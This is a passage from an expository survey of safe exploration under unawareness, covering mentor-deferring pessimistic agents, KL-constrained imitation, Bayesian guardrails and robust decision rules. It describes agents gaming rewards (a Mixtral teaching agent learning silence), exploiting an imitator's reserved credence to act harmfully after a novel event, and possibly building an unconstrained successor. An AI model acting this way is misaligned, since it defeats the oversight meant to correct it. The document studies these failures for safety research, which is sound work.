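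Innes and colleagues tested the agent on ten randomly generated problems, each with 21 yes-or-no variables, or about two million possible states. The agent started with one action and one outcome, and received 3,000 pieces of evidence, each either a trial or a message. Rewards ranged from 0 to 50. The table shows how far each type of agent's expected reward per trial was below the best policy's at the end.

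| Agent | Problem where the main agent did best | Problem where it did worst |
|---|---|---|
| Adds variables (main agent) | 0.34 | 0.97 |
| Never adds variables | 1.85 | 3.05 |
| Adds variables but forgets what it had learned | 0.78 | 1.44 |
| Knows every variable from the start | 0.08 | 0.03 |

The better final policy added little to the agent's total reward during training. On the first problem, that total was only 0.7 per cent higher than that of the agent that never added a variable. When the expert corrected mistakes much more readily, the total fell by about 30 per cent, partly because each message replaced a trial.

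The agent did not need a complete model to choose well. In one run of the barley problem, it never discovered the variables for weeds and infestation, and instead drew an arrow directly from insects to yield.

*Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (Innes and Lascarides, 2019) extends the method to sequences of actions. In one test, a robot fetches coffee for its owner and gets wet if it rains and it has no umbrella. At first it knows only how to move and whether its owner has coffee. It learns to do the job well, but a tolerant expert never tells it that it can pick up an umbrella, because it performs well enough that the expert doesn't step in. Innes and Lascarides prove that the robot's long-run loss ends up no greater than the loss the expert tolerates.

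Both papers assume that the expert knows the whole problem and never makes a mistake. This is reasonable in the fungus example, because the neighbour already knew about the fungus. But no expert could have told Lord Kelvin about radioactive heat, because nobody had discovered it yet.

### An action that reveals other actions

Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2014), in *MDPs with Unawareness*, study an agent that can make discoveries without an expert. A Markov decision process (MDP) is a standard model of a sequence of choices. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and the reward for each such move. In their version, the agent knows only some of the actions but has an "explore" action that may reveal others. In a video game, exploring might mean trying new combinations of buttons.

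Let D(1, t) be the probability that attempt number t reveals an action, if there is one left to find and all earlier attempts have failed. Whether the agent can learn to act near-optimally depends on the sum

D(1, 1) + D(1, 2) + D(1, 3) + …

If the sum is infinite, the agent can learn to act near-optimally, which means eventually earning an average reward within any chosen margin of the best possible, with any chosen probability below 1. If the sum is finite, and no single attempt is certain to succeed, no algorithm can guarantee this.

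The reason is that the chance of failing on all of the first T attempts is the product

[1 − D(1, 1)] × [1 − D(1, 2)] × … × [1 − D(1, T)].

If D(1, t) = 1/(t + 1)², the chance of failure after T attempts is (T + 2)/(2(T + 1)), which is about 55 per cent after ten attempts and always stays above 50 per cent. Even an agent that knows that exactly one better action exists, and knows its reward, has less than an even chance of finding it, however many attempts it makes. If D(1, t) = 1/(t + 1), the chance of failure is 1/(T + 1), which is about 1 per cent after 100 attempts and keeps falling towards zero.

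The sum also determines how long learning takes. If it grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of attempts, as it does for 1/(t + 1), the learning time grows only as a fixed power of the size of the problem. If the sum grows more slowly, the learning time grows faster than any fixed power and can grow exponentially.

Their algorithm, URMAX, also has a rule for when to stop exploring. In each state, it explores until the values of D(1, t) add up to ln(4N/δ), where N is the number of states and δ is the acceptable chance of failure. With ten states, a δ of 5 per cent and a 1 per cent chance of success on each attempt, it explores 669 times in each state. If it finds nothing in a state, it never explores there again.

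All this takes D as given. Halpern, Rong and Saxena treat D as the agent's subjective probability, so the agent still has to estimate how likely it is to find something it cannot describe. If the estimate is too high, the agent will stop exploring too soon.

In their model, exploring leaves the state of the world unchanged, so a failed attempt may reduce the agent's reward but cannot put it in a worse state. *MDPs with Unawareness in Robotics* (Rong, Halpern and Saxena, 2020) applied the model to a humanoid robot learning to walk. In one trial the robot had about 282 billion possible movements, most of which made it lose control and fall. It found 89 useful ones in 24 hours. The best gait from any of the trials moved the robot backwards at about 8 centimetres per second.

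Rong and colleagues count an action as useful only if it changes the state without destroying the robot or leaving it out of control. The robot was learning in a simulation, so it could fall over repeatedly while searching for such actions. But a simulation would not have revealed surprises like those in Bird and Layzell's circuits.

In *The Emergence of Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the agent starts with no list of actions. It generates strings of bytes, and the environment rejects any that it cannot use as an action. In one task, the environment accepted only about 1 per cent of the agent's attempts. The agent still learned the task, because a rejected attempt left it where it was and it could try again.

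### Giving a new state the average value

Unmodelled effects can also come from actions the agent already knows. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns*, study an agent that knows all its actions but can arrive in a state it has never thought of. Their example is a spacecraft leaving its home planet. The agent chooses actions by comparing values. The value of a state is the total reward the agent expects from that state onwards. A new state has no value yet, so the agent must assign it one before continuing.

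Zhu and colleagues give the new state the average value of the known states. If three known states have estimated values of 3, 5 and 10, the new one starts at 6, and the agent revises that estimate as it collects rewards.

The choice relies on what they call the *homeland condition*. Let B(s) be the highest expected total reward that any policy could earn from state s. The condition is that, with high probability, every unknown state s satisfies

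B(s) ≤ the average of B over the known states.

The same must hold for the value of each action in the state. That is, unknown states are probably no better than the average known state.

This pessimistic assumption lets the algorithm assign an optimistic value to a new state. For every known state, the algorithm keeps an upper estimate that is very likely to be at least as high as the state's true value. The average of these estimates is then at least as high as the average true value. Under the homeland condition, the new state's value is no higher than the average true value, so the average upper estimate is a safe upper estimate for the new state too. Zhu and colleagues show that a lower figure, such as 90 per cent of the average upper estimate, could underestimate the new state's value.

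The condition must hold both at the start and each time the agent adds a state to its list. Suppose the known states are worth 4 and 6, for an average of 5, and two unknown states are worth 2 and 5. The condition holds at first, because neither unknown state is worth more than the average. If the agent finds the state worth 2 first, the average falls to 4, and the remaining state, worth 5, breaks the condition. The agent cannot check in advance whether the condition will keep holding.

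Zhu and colleagues measure success by *regret*, the total expected reward that the agent loses during training compared with an agent that knew the best policy from the start. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is at most of the order of

√(H³SAT) + H⁴SA + H²S√T.

Here S is the number of states, A the number of actions, H the number of steps in an episode, and T the number of episodes. An episode is one attempt at the task, after which the agent returns to its starting state. δ is the chance that the guarantee fails, and it can be set in advance. "Of the order of" means the formula leaves out constants and logarithms.

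The total grows with the square root of T, so running 100 times as many episodes eventually multiplies the bound by only about ten. The average loss per episode therefore tends to zero, even though the agent started with an incomplete list of states.

The first two terms also appear in the bound for the original algorithm, which knows every state from the start. The third is added to account for unawareness. It is √(HS/A) times the first term, or 10 times as large in a problem with 10 steps, 100 states and 10 actions. Zhu and colleagues say that their bound matches the original one when H is at most A/S. With 10 steps and 100 states, that would require at least 1,000 actions.

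The proof also assumes that every action in any state has some minimum probability of leading to every other state in one step. For 10,000 episodes of 10 steps and a δ of 5 per cent, this minimum is about 0.4 per cent. Any given state then has at least a 98 per cent chance of turning up within the first 100 episodes, whatever the agent does.

The homeland condition allows disasters, since a state worth nothing is no better than average. These disasters cannot be permanent, because the agent can always leave a bad state by chance and in any case starts the next episode from home.

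### Whether the unknown should attract or repel

These algorithms differ in how they value something new before they have any evidence about it. URMAX builds on an older algorithm, RMAX, which treats any action it has not tried often enough as if it earned the highest possible reward. Zhu and colleagues use the average instead. Innes and Lascarides's agent leaves its existing values unchanged, in effect assuming that a new factor makes no difference. The surprise value v* is also set before there is any evidence, but it applies to effects that nobody has identified yet.

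High starting values encourage exploration, while low ones prevent it. Suppose a familiar action earns 5 and an untried one would earn 8. An agent that starts the untried action at 10 will try it, lower its estimate to 8 and keep using it. An agent that starts it at 3 will never try it, so the estimate will stay at 3. Similarly, the tribe that never skips its sunrise ritual never finds out whether the sun would rise without it.

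If the untried action earned only 2, the optimistic agent would lose 3 on each trial until it went back to the familiar action. But the pessimistic agent's loss in the first case is permanent, which is a good argument for optimism when the agent can recover from its mistakes.

### Mistakes that cannot be undone

Much of reinforcement learning theory assumes that an agent can get from any state to any other. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, point out that such an agent can recover from any mistake. They drop this assumption and ask what happens to an agent that is guaranteed to eventually act optimally in every environment a program could simulate.

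Such an agent can never stop trying things, because some behaviour it has neglected might be the best. Cohen and colleagues prove that, if no course of action earns nearly the maximum reward forever, the agent will with probability 1 eventually either destroy itself or lose the ability to do so. For an advanced agent, losing that ability would mean a great loss of capacity.

The guarantee of optimal behaviour holds even if the agent is destroyed. It compares the agent with the best policy available from its current position, and once the agent is in a trap, every policy does equally badly.

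*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that no algorithm can guarantee that it will avoid traps in an arbitrary environment. For example, an agent might face two unmarked doors, one safe and one fatal, in a world where it can't tell whether the two have been swapped. It sees the same things before opening a door in either case, so any rule that picks the safe door in one case picks the fatal door in the other.

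### An action that is usually good and sometimes fatal

Suppose an agent has 1,000 turns and a familiar action that always earns a reward of 1. A new action earns 2, but each use has a 1 per cent chance of failing and earning nothing. In one version, the agent continues with the next turn after a failure, while in the other, a failure ends all future rewards. The table shows the expected total reward for three policies.

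| Policy | Agent recovers from failure | Failure is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Always use the familiar action | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Always use the new action | 1,980 | 198 |
| Use the familiar action for 932 turns, then the new one for 68 | 1,067 | 1,030 |

An agent that gives the new action a high starting value will try it, almost certainly receive 2, and keep using it. This nearly doubles its earnings if it can recover, but otherwise it has about one chance in 23,000 of lasting all 1,000 turns.

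When failure is permanent, the right choice depends on how much the agent still has to lose. Let F be what it expects to earn after the current turn. The new action is better when

0.99 × (2 + F) > 1 + F,

which means when F is below 98. This is why the best policy saves the new action for the last 68 turns.

The average pay on the next turn is 1.98 in both versions, so an agent that looks only at this average will treat them alike. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) proves a similar result for planners that predict only the average next state. Such a planner can make the same predictions in two environments even though only one contains an irreversible outcome. It then acts the same way in both and so loses time in at least one.

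Averaging over many agents can also mislead. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) uses a variation on Russian roulette to show that the average over many separate runs can differ from the average along a single run. Here, many agents who each use the new action once receive an average reward of 1.98. If failure is permanent, a single agent who kept using it forever would eventually fail, and its average reward per turn would then fall towards zero.

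The agent can't find out by experimenting which version it is in, because the two look exactly the same until the first failure. It also can't measure the risk safely. If failure is permanent, the agent has only about a 5 per cent chance of surviving the roughly 300 trials the measurement takes.

Exploring can be worthwhile even when it risks permanent harm. Suppose there is a 99 per cent chance that the new action is safe and a 1 per cent chance that it kills the agent on the first use. A single trial then shows whether the action is safe. An agent that tries the action at once and, if it survives, keeps using it earns 1,980 on average.

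The first use carries a 1 per cent risk of death whether or not the danger recurs, but the agent should try the action immediately if the danger doesn't recur and wait until near the end if it does. To tell these cases apart before acting, the agent needs information from outside its own trials. It could use records of what happened to other agents, or ask a mentor, as Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) propose in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*.

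## Choosing by the worst case among the most probable models

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that judges each plan by the worst result that any of its most probable models predicts. The agent has a mentor, and it lets the mentor act if all its own plans look worthless or the mentor seems likely to do much better. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent, if pessimistic enough, will probably never be the first to bring about a given kind of event, even if nobody has told it that the event is dangerous.

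### Ranking the models

The agent starts with a finite or infinite list of models and updates their weights by Bayes' rule. Each model predicts the observations and rewards that would follow any sequence of actions. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. A policy's value under a model is the average reward the model predicts for it, with earlier rewards counting for more, so values also lie between 0 and 1.

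At every step the agent does the following:

1. It ranks the models by their current weight.
2. It keeps the top models, adding them in order until their total weight exceeds β, a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses.
3. For each policy, it finds the lowest value that any of the kept models predicts.
4. It picks the policy for which this lowest value is highest.

Suppose there are three models and two possible acts, one risky and one safe.

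| | Weight | Value of risky act | Value of safe act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.90 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Model B | 0.08 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Model C | 0.02 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Worst case at β = 0.85 (A only) | | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Worst case at β = 0.95 (A and B) | | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The agent takes the risky act at β = 0.85 and the safe one at β = 0.95. An agent that maximised expected value would take the risky act, which is worth 0.826 on average.

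The weights only determine which models the agent keeps. Once B is in the top set, its low figure for the risky act counts as much at a weight of 8 per cent as it would at 40 per cent. Model C has no influence at β = 0.95, however bad the outcome it predicts. β therefore roughly determines how improbable a danger must be before the agent ignores it.

### When the agent asks the mentor

Low estimates discourage exploration, so Cohen and Hutter have the mentor do the exploring. The mentor can be a person or a policy already known to be safe. The agent keeps a second set of weights over models of how the mentor behaves.

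To decide whether to defer to the mentor, the agent randomly draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor, according to their weights. It calculates X, the value of the mentor's policy in that world, and Y, its own best worst-case value. It defers if X > Y + Z, where Z is random noise that is always positive, or if Y is zero.

In the example, Y is 0.5 at β = 0.95. Suppose the agent is sure that the mentor would take the risky act, and Z is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. The agent draws model A 90 per cent of the time. X is then 0.9, which is 0.4 more than Y, and Z is below 0.4 in a fifth of these cases, so the agent defers 18 per cent of the time overall. If it draws B or C, the mentor's policy looks worse than its own, so it acts for itself.

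The rule about Y = 0 matters most for safety. Cohen and Hutter assume that the agent's rewards never fall below some small positive amount, so the agent never receives zero reward, though it can still treat zero reward as a possible outcome to avoid.

### Why the agent respects precedent

Let E be a kind of event that the agent's latest action can complete, such as "someone has just offered a cash reward for dead snakes". Let μ be the true environment, and let μ_E be a model that is identical to μ until E happens, after which the reward is zero forever.

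As an account of the world, μ_E is usually absurd. A model in which the first bounty ends all reward contains nothing about snake breeding or any other mechanism. But until someone offers a bounty, it makes exactly the same predictions as the truth, so no evidence can count against it. For an agent trying to learn about invisible harms, this was a nuisance. Cohen and Hutter make it the basis of their proof, which runs as follows:

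1. The agent's list includes every model within certain limits on computing time and memory. If a program can recognise E within suitable limits, μ_E is on the list.
2. Let c_E be the prior weight of μ_E divided by that of μ. As long as E has not happened, this ratio stays the same.
3. If the weight of μ_E is above 1 − β, it must be in the top set, because the models outside that set have a total weight below 1 − β.
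4. Any policy that would trigger E immediately then has a worst-case value of zero. The agent prefers any policy with a positive worst case, and if there is none, it defers to the mentor.

The argument can fail only if the weight of the true model falls so low that μ_E drops out of the top set with it. Bad luck in the early evidence could cause this. But the inverse of the true model's weight behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game, and a gambler in a fair game has at most one chance in k of ever multiplying the stake by k. This gives the bound:

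P(the agent never causes E before the mentor does) ≥ 1 − (1 − β) / (c_E × w(μ)),

where w(μ) is the prior weight of the true environment.

Models like μ_E work like a catch-all for each action. They leave out the mechanism and assign the lowest possible surprise value, zero. Unlike a uniform reserve, they can change the agent's choice, because they predict this value only for acts without a precedent. A Governor who reasoned this way would leave the snakes alone without having thought of breeding.

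### How much pessimism the bound requires

Suppose the true environment has a prior weight of 0.1 and c_E is 0.01, so c_E × w(μ) is 0.001. Keeping the failure chance to at most 5 per cent then requires 1 − β to be at most 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005, so β must be at least 0.99995. At β = 0.99, which sounds cautious, the formula gives 1 − 10 = −9, so it provides no guarantee.

| Prior weight of truth, w(μ) | Relative weight of μ_E, c_E | β needed for a 5% failure chance |
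|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.99995 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.99955 |
| 0.1 | one in a million | 0.999999995 |

Cohen and Hutter point out that the mentor could take all the actions for an initial period, after which w(μ) might be much larger. The second row shows that the benefit is limited. However long this period lasts, it doesn't raise c_E, because μ_E and μ give the same predictions for everything that happens during it.

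c_E depends on how complicated the event E is. If each extra bit of program halves a model's weight, a seven-bit description of E gives a c_E of about 0.008, and a 20-bit description gives about one in a million. Twenty bits is less than three typed characters, and most disasters would take far more bits to specify.

A single 5 per cent chance of failure covers all events whose c_E is at least 0.01, because the proof fails only if the true model's weight sinks too low. Designers don't have to list or define these events, but to use the theorem they need a limit on how hard such an event is to compute. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen, posting on the AI Alignment Forum as michaelcohen, 2020) gives the example "Everyone is probably about to be dead."

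The theorem applies to actions that complete E immediately. An action that will probably lead to E years later, through a slow effect such as snake breeding, counts as a separate event, which may be much harder to compute.

### Matching the mentor

Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's, and that the probability of asking the mentor falls towards zero. Both results hold with probability 1 if the true environment and the mentor's true policy are on the agent's lists.

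Over time, each model either comes to predict the agent's observations correctly or loses all its weight. Every model in the top set then correctly predicts the results of the agent's own policy, so the worst case among them is close to that policy's real value. If the mentor's policy kept looking better under some surviving model, the agent would keep deferring to the mentor often enough to learn what that policy achieves, and would then adopt a policy at least as good.

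Without a mentor, models that predict zero reward can cripple an agent. Meulemans and colleagues describe the "dogmatic prior" of Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter, which gives AIXI a strong belief that any departure from some arbitrary policy will bring zero reward forever. Even a weak form of this belief is enough to hold the pessimistic agent back. The mentor doesn't share the belief, and once it has departed from the policy and rewards have continued, the model is refuted and no longer constrains the agent.

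Neither result gives a time for any of this. The agent could also keep asking questions forever, even as its probability of asking falls. If it asked with probability 1/t at step t, it would ask about seven times in its first 1,000 steps and 14 times in its first million, and it would never stop.

Simpler settings allow stronger results. Plaut and colleagues give a guarantee of high reward in Markov decision processes with irreversible mistakes, even if the mentor is not optimal. They note that Vanessa Kosoy's delegative agent can outperform its mentor and approach the best possible reward if the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the optimal one.

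### The mentor can take the last step

Cohen and Hutter's guarantee covers only what the agent does on its own, so it doesn't cover the snakes if the mentor offers the bounty. This seems a fair division of labour, since the mentor needs only to avoid causing disasters, not to recognise when the agent is about to cause one. But the mentor may have to act in situations that the agent has created.

One of Cohen and Hutter's examples shows how this can go wrong. The mentor chooses between heads and tails by flipping a fair coin. Heads earns 1 and tails earns a half. Whatever the value of β, the agent eventually chooses heads noticeably more than half the time, so it earns more than the mentor. If the mentor made every choice, an outside observer would probably never become 99 per cent sure that the coin is biased. With the agent in charge most of the time, the observer is certain to become that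 sure eventually.

This doesn't contradict the precedent theorem. For β close enough to 1, the agent will probably not make the choice that convinces the observer. Someone has to make it, so it will usually be the mentor, whose ordinary coin flip completes a pattern that the agent has built up. A mentor who would never cause a disaster from a normal starting point might cause one after the agent has built up such a pattern.

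### Safety against usefulness

The guarantee does not hold if the true environment is not on the list, because w(μ) is then zero. Even if it is on the list, nobody could run the agent as described. Cohen and Hutter give an algorithm that finds a nearly optimal action by examining every possible future up to some horizon. If each reward counts for 1 per cent less than the one before, and values must be accurate to 0.01, the agent must look 459 steps ahead. With only two possible actions, two observations and three rewards at each step, there are about 10⁴⁹⁵ futures to examine.

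Another difficulty would remain even with unlimited computing power. Rohin Shah, who summarised the work in a comment on michaelcohen's post, doubts that a method can ignore what people value and still be both safe enough to rule out all catastrophes and useful enough to replace other kinds of AI. If β is high enough for safety, the agent may always defer to its mentor. Cohen concedes that a safe value of β might leave the agent unable to do much better than the mentor. Shah still thinks the approach is valuable, and thinks people underrate the point that avoiding extreme actions in new situations would be enough to prevent the worst outcomes.

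The deferral could continue for many steps. Suppose the agent has 1 per cent credence that all reward will stop at some step whatever it does, and assigns a fraction 1/(n(n + 1)) of this credence to step n. At β = 0.99995, the model in which reward stops at the current step is sure to be in the top set for each of the first 13 steps, so the agent defers every time. At β = 0.999999995, it defers for about the first 1,400. Asking the mentor does not prevent this kind of danger, and a large class of models contains many similar dangers.

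Cohen and Hutter argue informally that the agent would still be useful, because people often fail to exploit patterns that are 99 per cent likely to be real given what they have seen, and a 99 per cent pessimistic agent would exploit them. That may be true, but the bound in the worked example guaranteed nothing at 99 per cent, so the arguments for usefulness and safety rely on different values of β.

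### Staying close to an imitator

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that training an imitator of the mentor, then forbidding the agent to stray far from what the imitator would do, gives weak protection if the imitator is a good Bayesian. This method might seem simpler than choosing by the worst case. Developers of language models do something similar when they train a model to earn rewards but penalise it for moving away from an earlier model that imitates human text.

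The usual measure of distance between policies is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, the average evidence an observer watching the new policy would get that it is not the old one. Suppose a trusted person never does some terrible thing, but an imitator of that person can't rule it out and gives it a probability of 0.5 per cent. An agent that matches the imitator, and so really does the terrible thing 0.5 per cent of the time, has a KL divergence of zero from the imitator but an infinite divergence from the person.

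This gap becomes much more serious in new situations. Let E be an event that the imitator has never seen. One model of the demonstrator is "acts like a normal person until E, then maximises reward by any means". The imitator can't discard this model, because it has predicted the person's behaviour perfectly so far. If the model's weight is one in a million, an agent can wait for E and then follow the model for the rest of its life, with a total KL divergence of about 20 bits. This total does not grow with the number of harmful actions, because only the switch adds to it.

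The construction is the same as in the precedent theorem, except that the reserved probability covers what a person might do after E rather than what might happen in the world. In the precedent theorem, the pessimistic agent assumes the worst case, so reserving credence for the unprecedented makes it cautious. Here, an agent that only has to resemble the imitator can exploit the reserved credence by choosing whichever possibility gives it the most reward.

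More training data hardly helps. As the record grows, the simplest event that has not yet happened becomes more complex, and therefore harder to exploit, but Cohen and colleagues prove that its complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

They also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an open language model. An agent played a teacher and earned reward when a simulated student's replies sounded positive, subject to a KL limit of 10 or 20 nats per conversation (a nat is about 1.4 bits). The agent learned to say nothing, which often made the student say nothing too. The student's empty replies counted as neutral and earned the agent half the maximum reward. A 10-nat limit would allow behaviour to which the imitator assigns a probability of about 1 in 22,000 per conversation, and the researchers doubt that even that share of real teachers would repeatedly answer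 a student with silence. When another language model compared transcripts, it rated the original model's teaching above the 20-nat agent's 89 per cent of the time.

The experiment supports part of the theory. The agent moved the imitator into a simple, unlikely pattern and then stayed there with little further penalty. But it did not wait for an unprecedented event. The theorem also concerns behaviour that is simple because it maximises reward, and the agent's silence was simple for other reasons.

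### Using the lowest probability

The 2024 paper recommends a pessimistic imitator as the remedy. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda had already designed one in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021). This imitator keeps the most probable models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability.

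If three models give an action probabilities of 0.44, 0.22 and 0.11, the imitator takes it with probability 0.11. As long as the true model is among those kept, the imitator is never more likely than the demonstrator to take any given action. An agent that stays close to this imitator is therefore at least as close to the demonstrator, and it cannot take an action that the demonstrator would never take.

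The rule for keeping models differs slightly from the one with β. A model stays if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. The chance that the true model ever drops out is at most α divided by the true model's prior weight.

In a simulation, the imitator chose restaurants on behalf of a travel agent whose three clients would leave if the recommendations stopped matching their tastes. Across 20 runs, no client left, and the imitator asked for help an average of about 487 times in 32,768 steps, about three-eighths of which involved a client. The theory does not predict this result. It limits the sum of the cubes of the asking probabilities, but if the 531,441 models start with equal weight, the limit is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, and the sum could not have exceeded 32,768 even if the imitator had asked at every step.

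Nobody has found a practical version of this method for large models. A committee of separately trained models might approximate the top set, but the 2024 paper warns against relying on such a committee where catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the relevant possibilities.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, use the same top set to block individual actions. Their guardrail rejects an action if any theory in the set gives it a probability of harm above a threshold. They tested it on an agent choosing among ten options, with an "explosion" whenever a reward was too high. There were 1,024 possible theories, all equally likely at first, so a 95 per cent guarantee requires α to be below about 0.00005. With α close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, which kept both deaths and rewards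 low. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and the agent often died. Intermediate values performed much like a guardrail that averaged over the theories.

The threshold also matters. Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many deaths at a threshold of 10 per cent, because a run of 25 actions, each with a 10 per cent risk of death, is fatal 93 per cent of the time. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem and suggest a mentor as a possible solution.

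### Golden handcuffs

In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) use ordinary expected value instead of a top set. Real rewards still lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's models also allow for rewards as low as −L, for some large L. An agent used to good rewards can therefore gain little from trying something new but, by its models, could lose a great deal. −L acts as a very low surprise value, v*.

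If C instead predicts −L for the risky act in the three-model example, the act's expected value is 0.826 − 0.02L, which is below the safe act's 0.5 once L exceeds about 16. The pessimistic agent ignored C entirely at β = 0.95, but the expected value includes every model, so a worse outcome can make up for a lower probability.

The agent lets a mentor act whenever its best expected value falls to −1 or below. If it assigns probability q to every future reward being −L, its expected value is at most 1 − (L + 1)q, so it must defer once q reaches 2/(L + 1). With L = 999, that is 0.2 per cent. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if L is at least 2^(K + C), the agent will never cause E before a mentor does. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises E, and C is a constant that doesn't depend on E. This improves on the 2020 result, which held only with high probability and weakened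 as the true environment became more complicated.

Events also become less novel at a definite rate. If L is 1,000 times the minimum for some event, the mentors must cause it at least 36 times before the agent can cause it.

The method requires a lot of deferral. Each extra bit in the description of E doubles the L required, and the upper bound on the expected number of safety deferrals grows in proportion to L. If L is a million, the true environment has a prior weight of one in a million and each reward counts for 1 per cent less than the one before, that bound is about 1.4 billion steps. The agent also hands over to a mentor at random times to learn. Ebtekar and Cohen show that the agent does nearly as well as its best mentor on all but a shrinking fraction of steps, and that the fraction of time under a mentor's control tends to zero. But on the schedule in their theorem, with the same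 discounting, these random handovers alone would put mentors in control about 70 per cent of the time around the millionth step and about 4 per cent around the trillionth.

The agent remains uncomputable. It also treats good surprises like bad ones, so it can't achieve anything that is beyond all the mentors. Ebtekar and Cohen also worry that it might build a successor without the same constraints. A mentor could then take control of the original agent but still be unable to stop the successor.

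## Decision rules for an agent whose models are all wrong

The pessimistic agent's safety guarantee requires the true environment to be on its list of models. Economists and learning theorists have designed other rules for agents that expect every model on the list to be wrong. Under some of these rules, the agent evaluates an act partly by using probability distributions outside this list, while others use hypotheses that describe only part of the world. But an unmodelled pathway can lead to an outcome that all the agent's models rule out, and several of the best-known rules give such outcomes no weight.

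### Taking the worst of a set of distributions

An agent that can't settle on one probability distribution can work with a set of them, which philosophers call *imprecise credence*. In 1989, Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, gave the standard rule for acting on such a set. If C is the set, f an act and u the agent's utility, the value of the act is

V(f) = minimum over P in C of E_P[u(f)],

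where E_P is the average under the distribution P. The agent works out the act's expected utility under each distribution, keeps the lowest figure, and chooses the act for which that figure is highest.

Gilboa and Schmeidler derive this rule from axioms about preferences, two of which distinguish it from ordinary expected utility. Under the first, uncertainty aversion, an agent indifferent between two acts likes any mixture of them at least as much as either one. For example, if an agent puts the probability of rain between 30 and 70 per cent, the rule assigns a value of 0.3 to a bet that pays 1 if it rains, and the same value to a bet that pays 1 if it stays dry. Tossing a coin to decide between the bets is worth 0.5, because the chance of winning is one half whatever the weather. Under the second axiom, certainty-independence, mixing each of two acts with the same sure payoff in the same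 proportion doesn't change which one the agent prefers, because a sure payoff can't hedge against anything.

Suppose the Governor's set contains every probability of snake breeding from 0 to 30 per cent. His bounty's lowest expected utility is then −1 − 4 × 0.3 = −2.2, which is below the −2 he expects without it, so he drops the bounty. He can do this even if he thinks 30 per cent is far too high, as long as he can't exclude it. But if he has never thought of breeding, and no distribution in his set allows the snakes to increase, the bounty's lowest expected utility is −1, so he keeps it.

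### Penalising departures from a model

The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent adapted an idea from control engineering, where designers want a controller to work even if their model of the machine is slightly wrong. In Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2004), *Robust Control and Model Misspecification*, the decision-maker has one reference model, q, and fears that the data come from some distortion of it. Their multiplier rule values an act at

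V(f) = minimum over all p of { E_p[u(f)] + λ × R(p‖q) }.

R(p‖q) is the *relative entropy* of p from q, also called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. When the outcomes s are discrete, it is the sum of p(s) × ln(p(s)/q(s)) over all s.

We can picture an opponent who chooses the probabilities p to make the act look as bad as possible, but who pays λ for every nat of relative entropy. If λ is very large, the opponent can't afford to change anything and the rule reduces to expected utility. As λ shrinks towards zero, the value falls towards the worst outcome that q allows. The opponent's best strategy is to multiply each outcome's probability by exp(−u/λ) and rescale the results to add up to 1. This gives a formula that uses only the reference model:

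V(f) = −λ × ln E_q[exp(−u(f)/λ)].

Suppose λ is 10 and an act pays +1, except for a 0.001 probability of −100. Its expected value is about 0.90, but its robust value is

−10 × ln(0.999 × e^(−0.1) + 0.001 × e^10) ≈ −31.

The opponent has raised the probability of the loss from 0.1 to 96 per cent. This lowers the expected utility to −96, and the penalty adds back about 65.

Now suppose the reference model leaves out the loss and predicts +1 for certain. The robust value is then +1, whatever λ is. To give the loss any weight, the opponent would need a p(s) above zero where q(s) is zero, which would make the ratio p(s)/q(s) infinite, and the penalty with it.

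The table shows how the value changes with the probability that the reference model gives to the loss, for λ = 10.

| Probability of the loss in the reference model | Value if the loss is −100 | Value if the loss is −1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | −31 | −931 |
| 1 in a million | 0.76 | −862 |
| 1 in a billion | 1.00 | −793 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the right-hand column, adding a one-in-a-billion disaster to the model lowers the act's value by almost 800. Disasters left out of the model don't affect that value, even though unmodelled pathways are the reason for doubting the model.

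The rule makes more sense for small errors. In *Structured ambiguity and model misspecification*, Hansen and Sargent consider alternatives that only have to be statistically close to a model, so telling the two apart would take a lot of data. But the distortion in the −100 example has a relative entropy of about 6.5 nats from the reference model, so if it were true, a single trial would on average shift the odds in its favour by a factor of about 650.

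### Treating every model as an approximation

Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, combine the two rules. Their decision-maker has a set Q of *structured models*, which have some scientific motivation, such as the climate models a government consults. The decision-maker suspects that all of them are wrong, and so also considers *unstructured* distributions, which have no scientific motivation and serve only to test how badly an act could turn out. The value of an act is

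V(f) = minimum over all p of { E_p[u(f)] + minimum over q in Q of c(p, q) },

where c(p, q) measures the distance from q to p. The opponent can now choose any distribution, and pays according to its distance from the nearest structured model. If c is λ times relative entropy, this amounts to calculating the multiplier value under each model in Q and taking the lowest.

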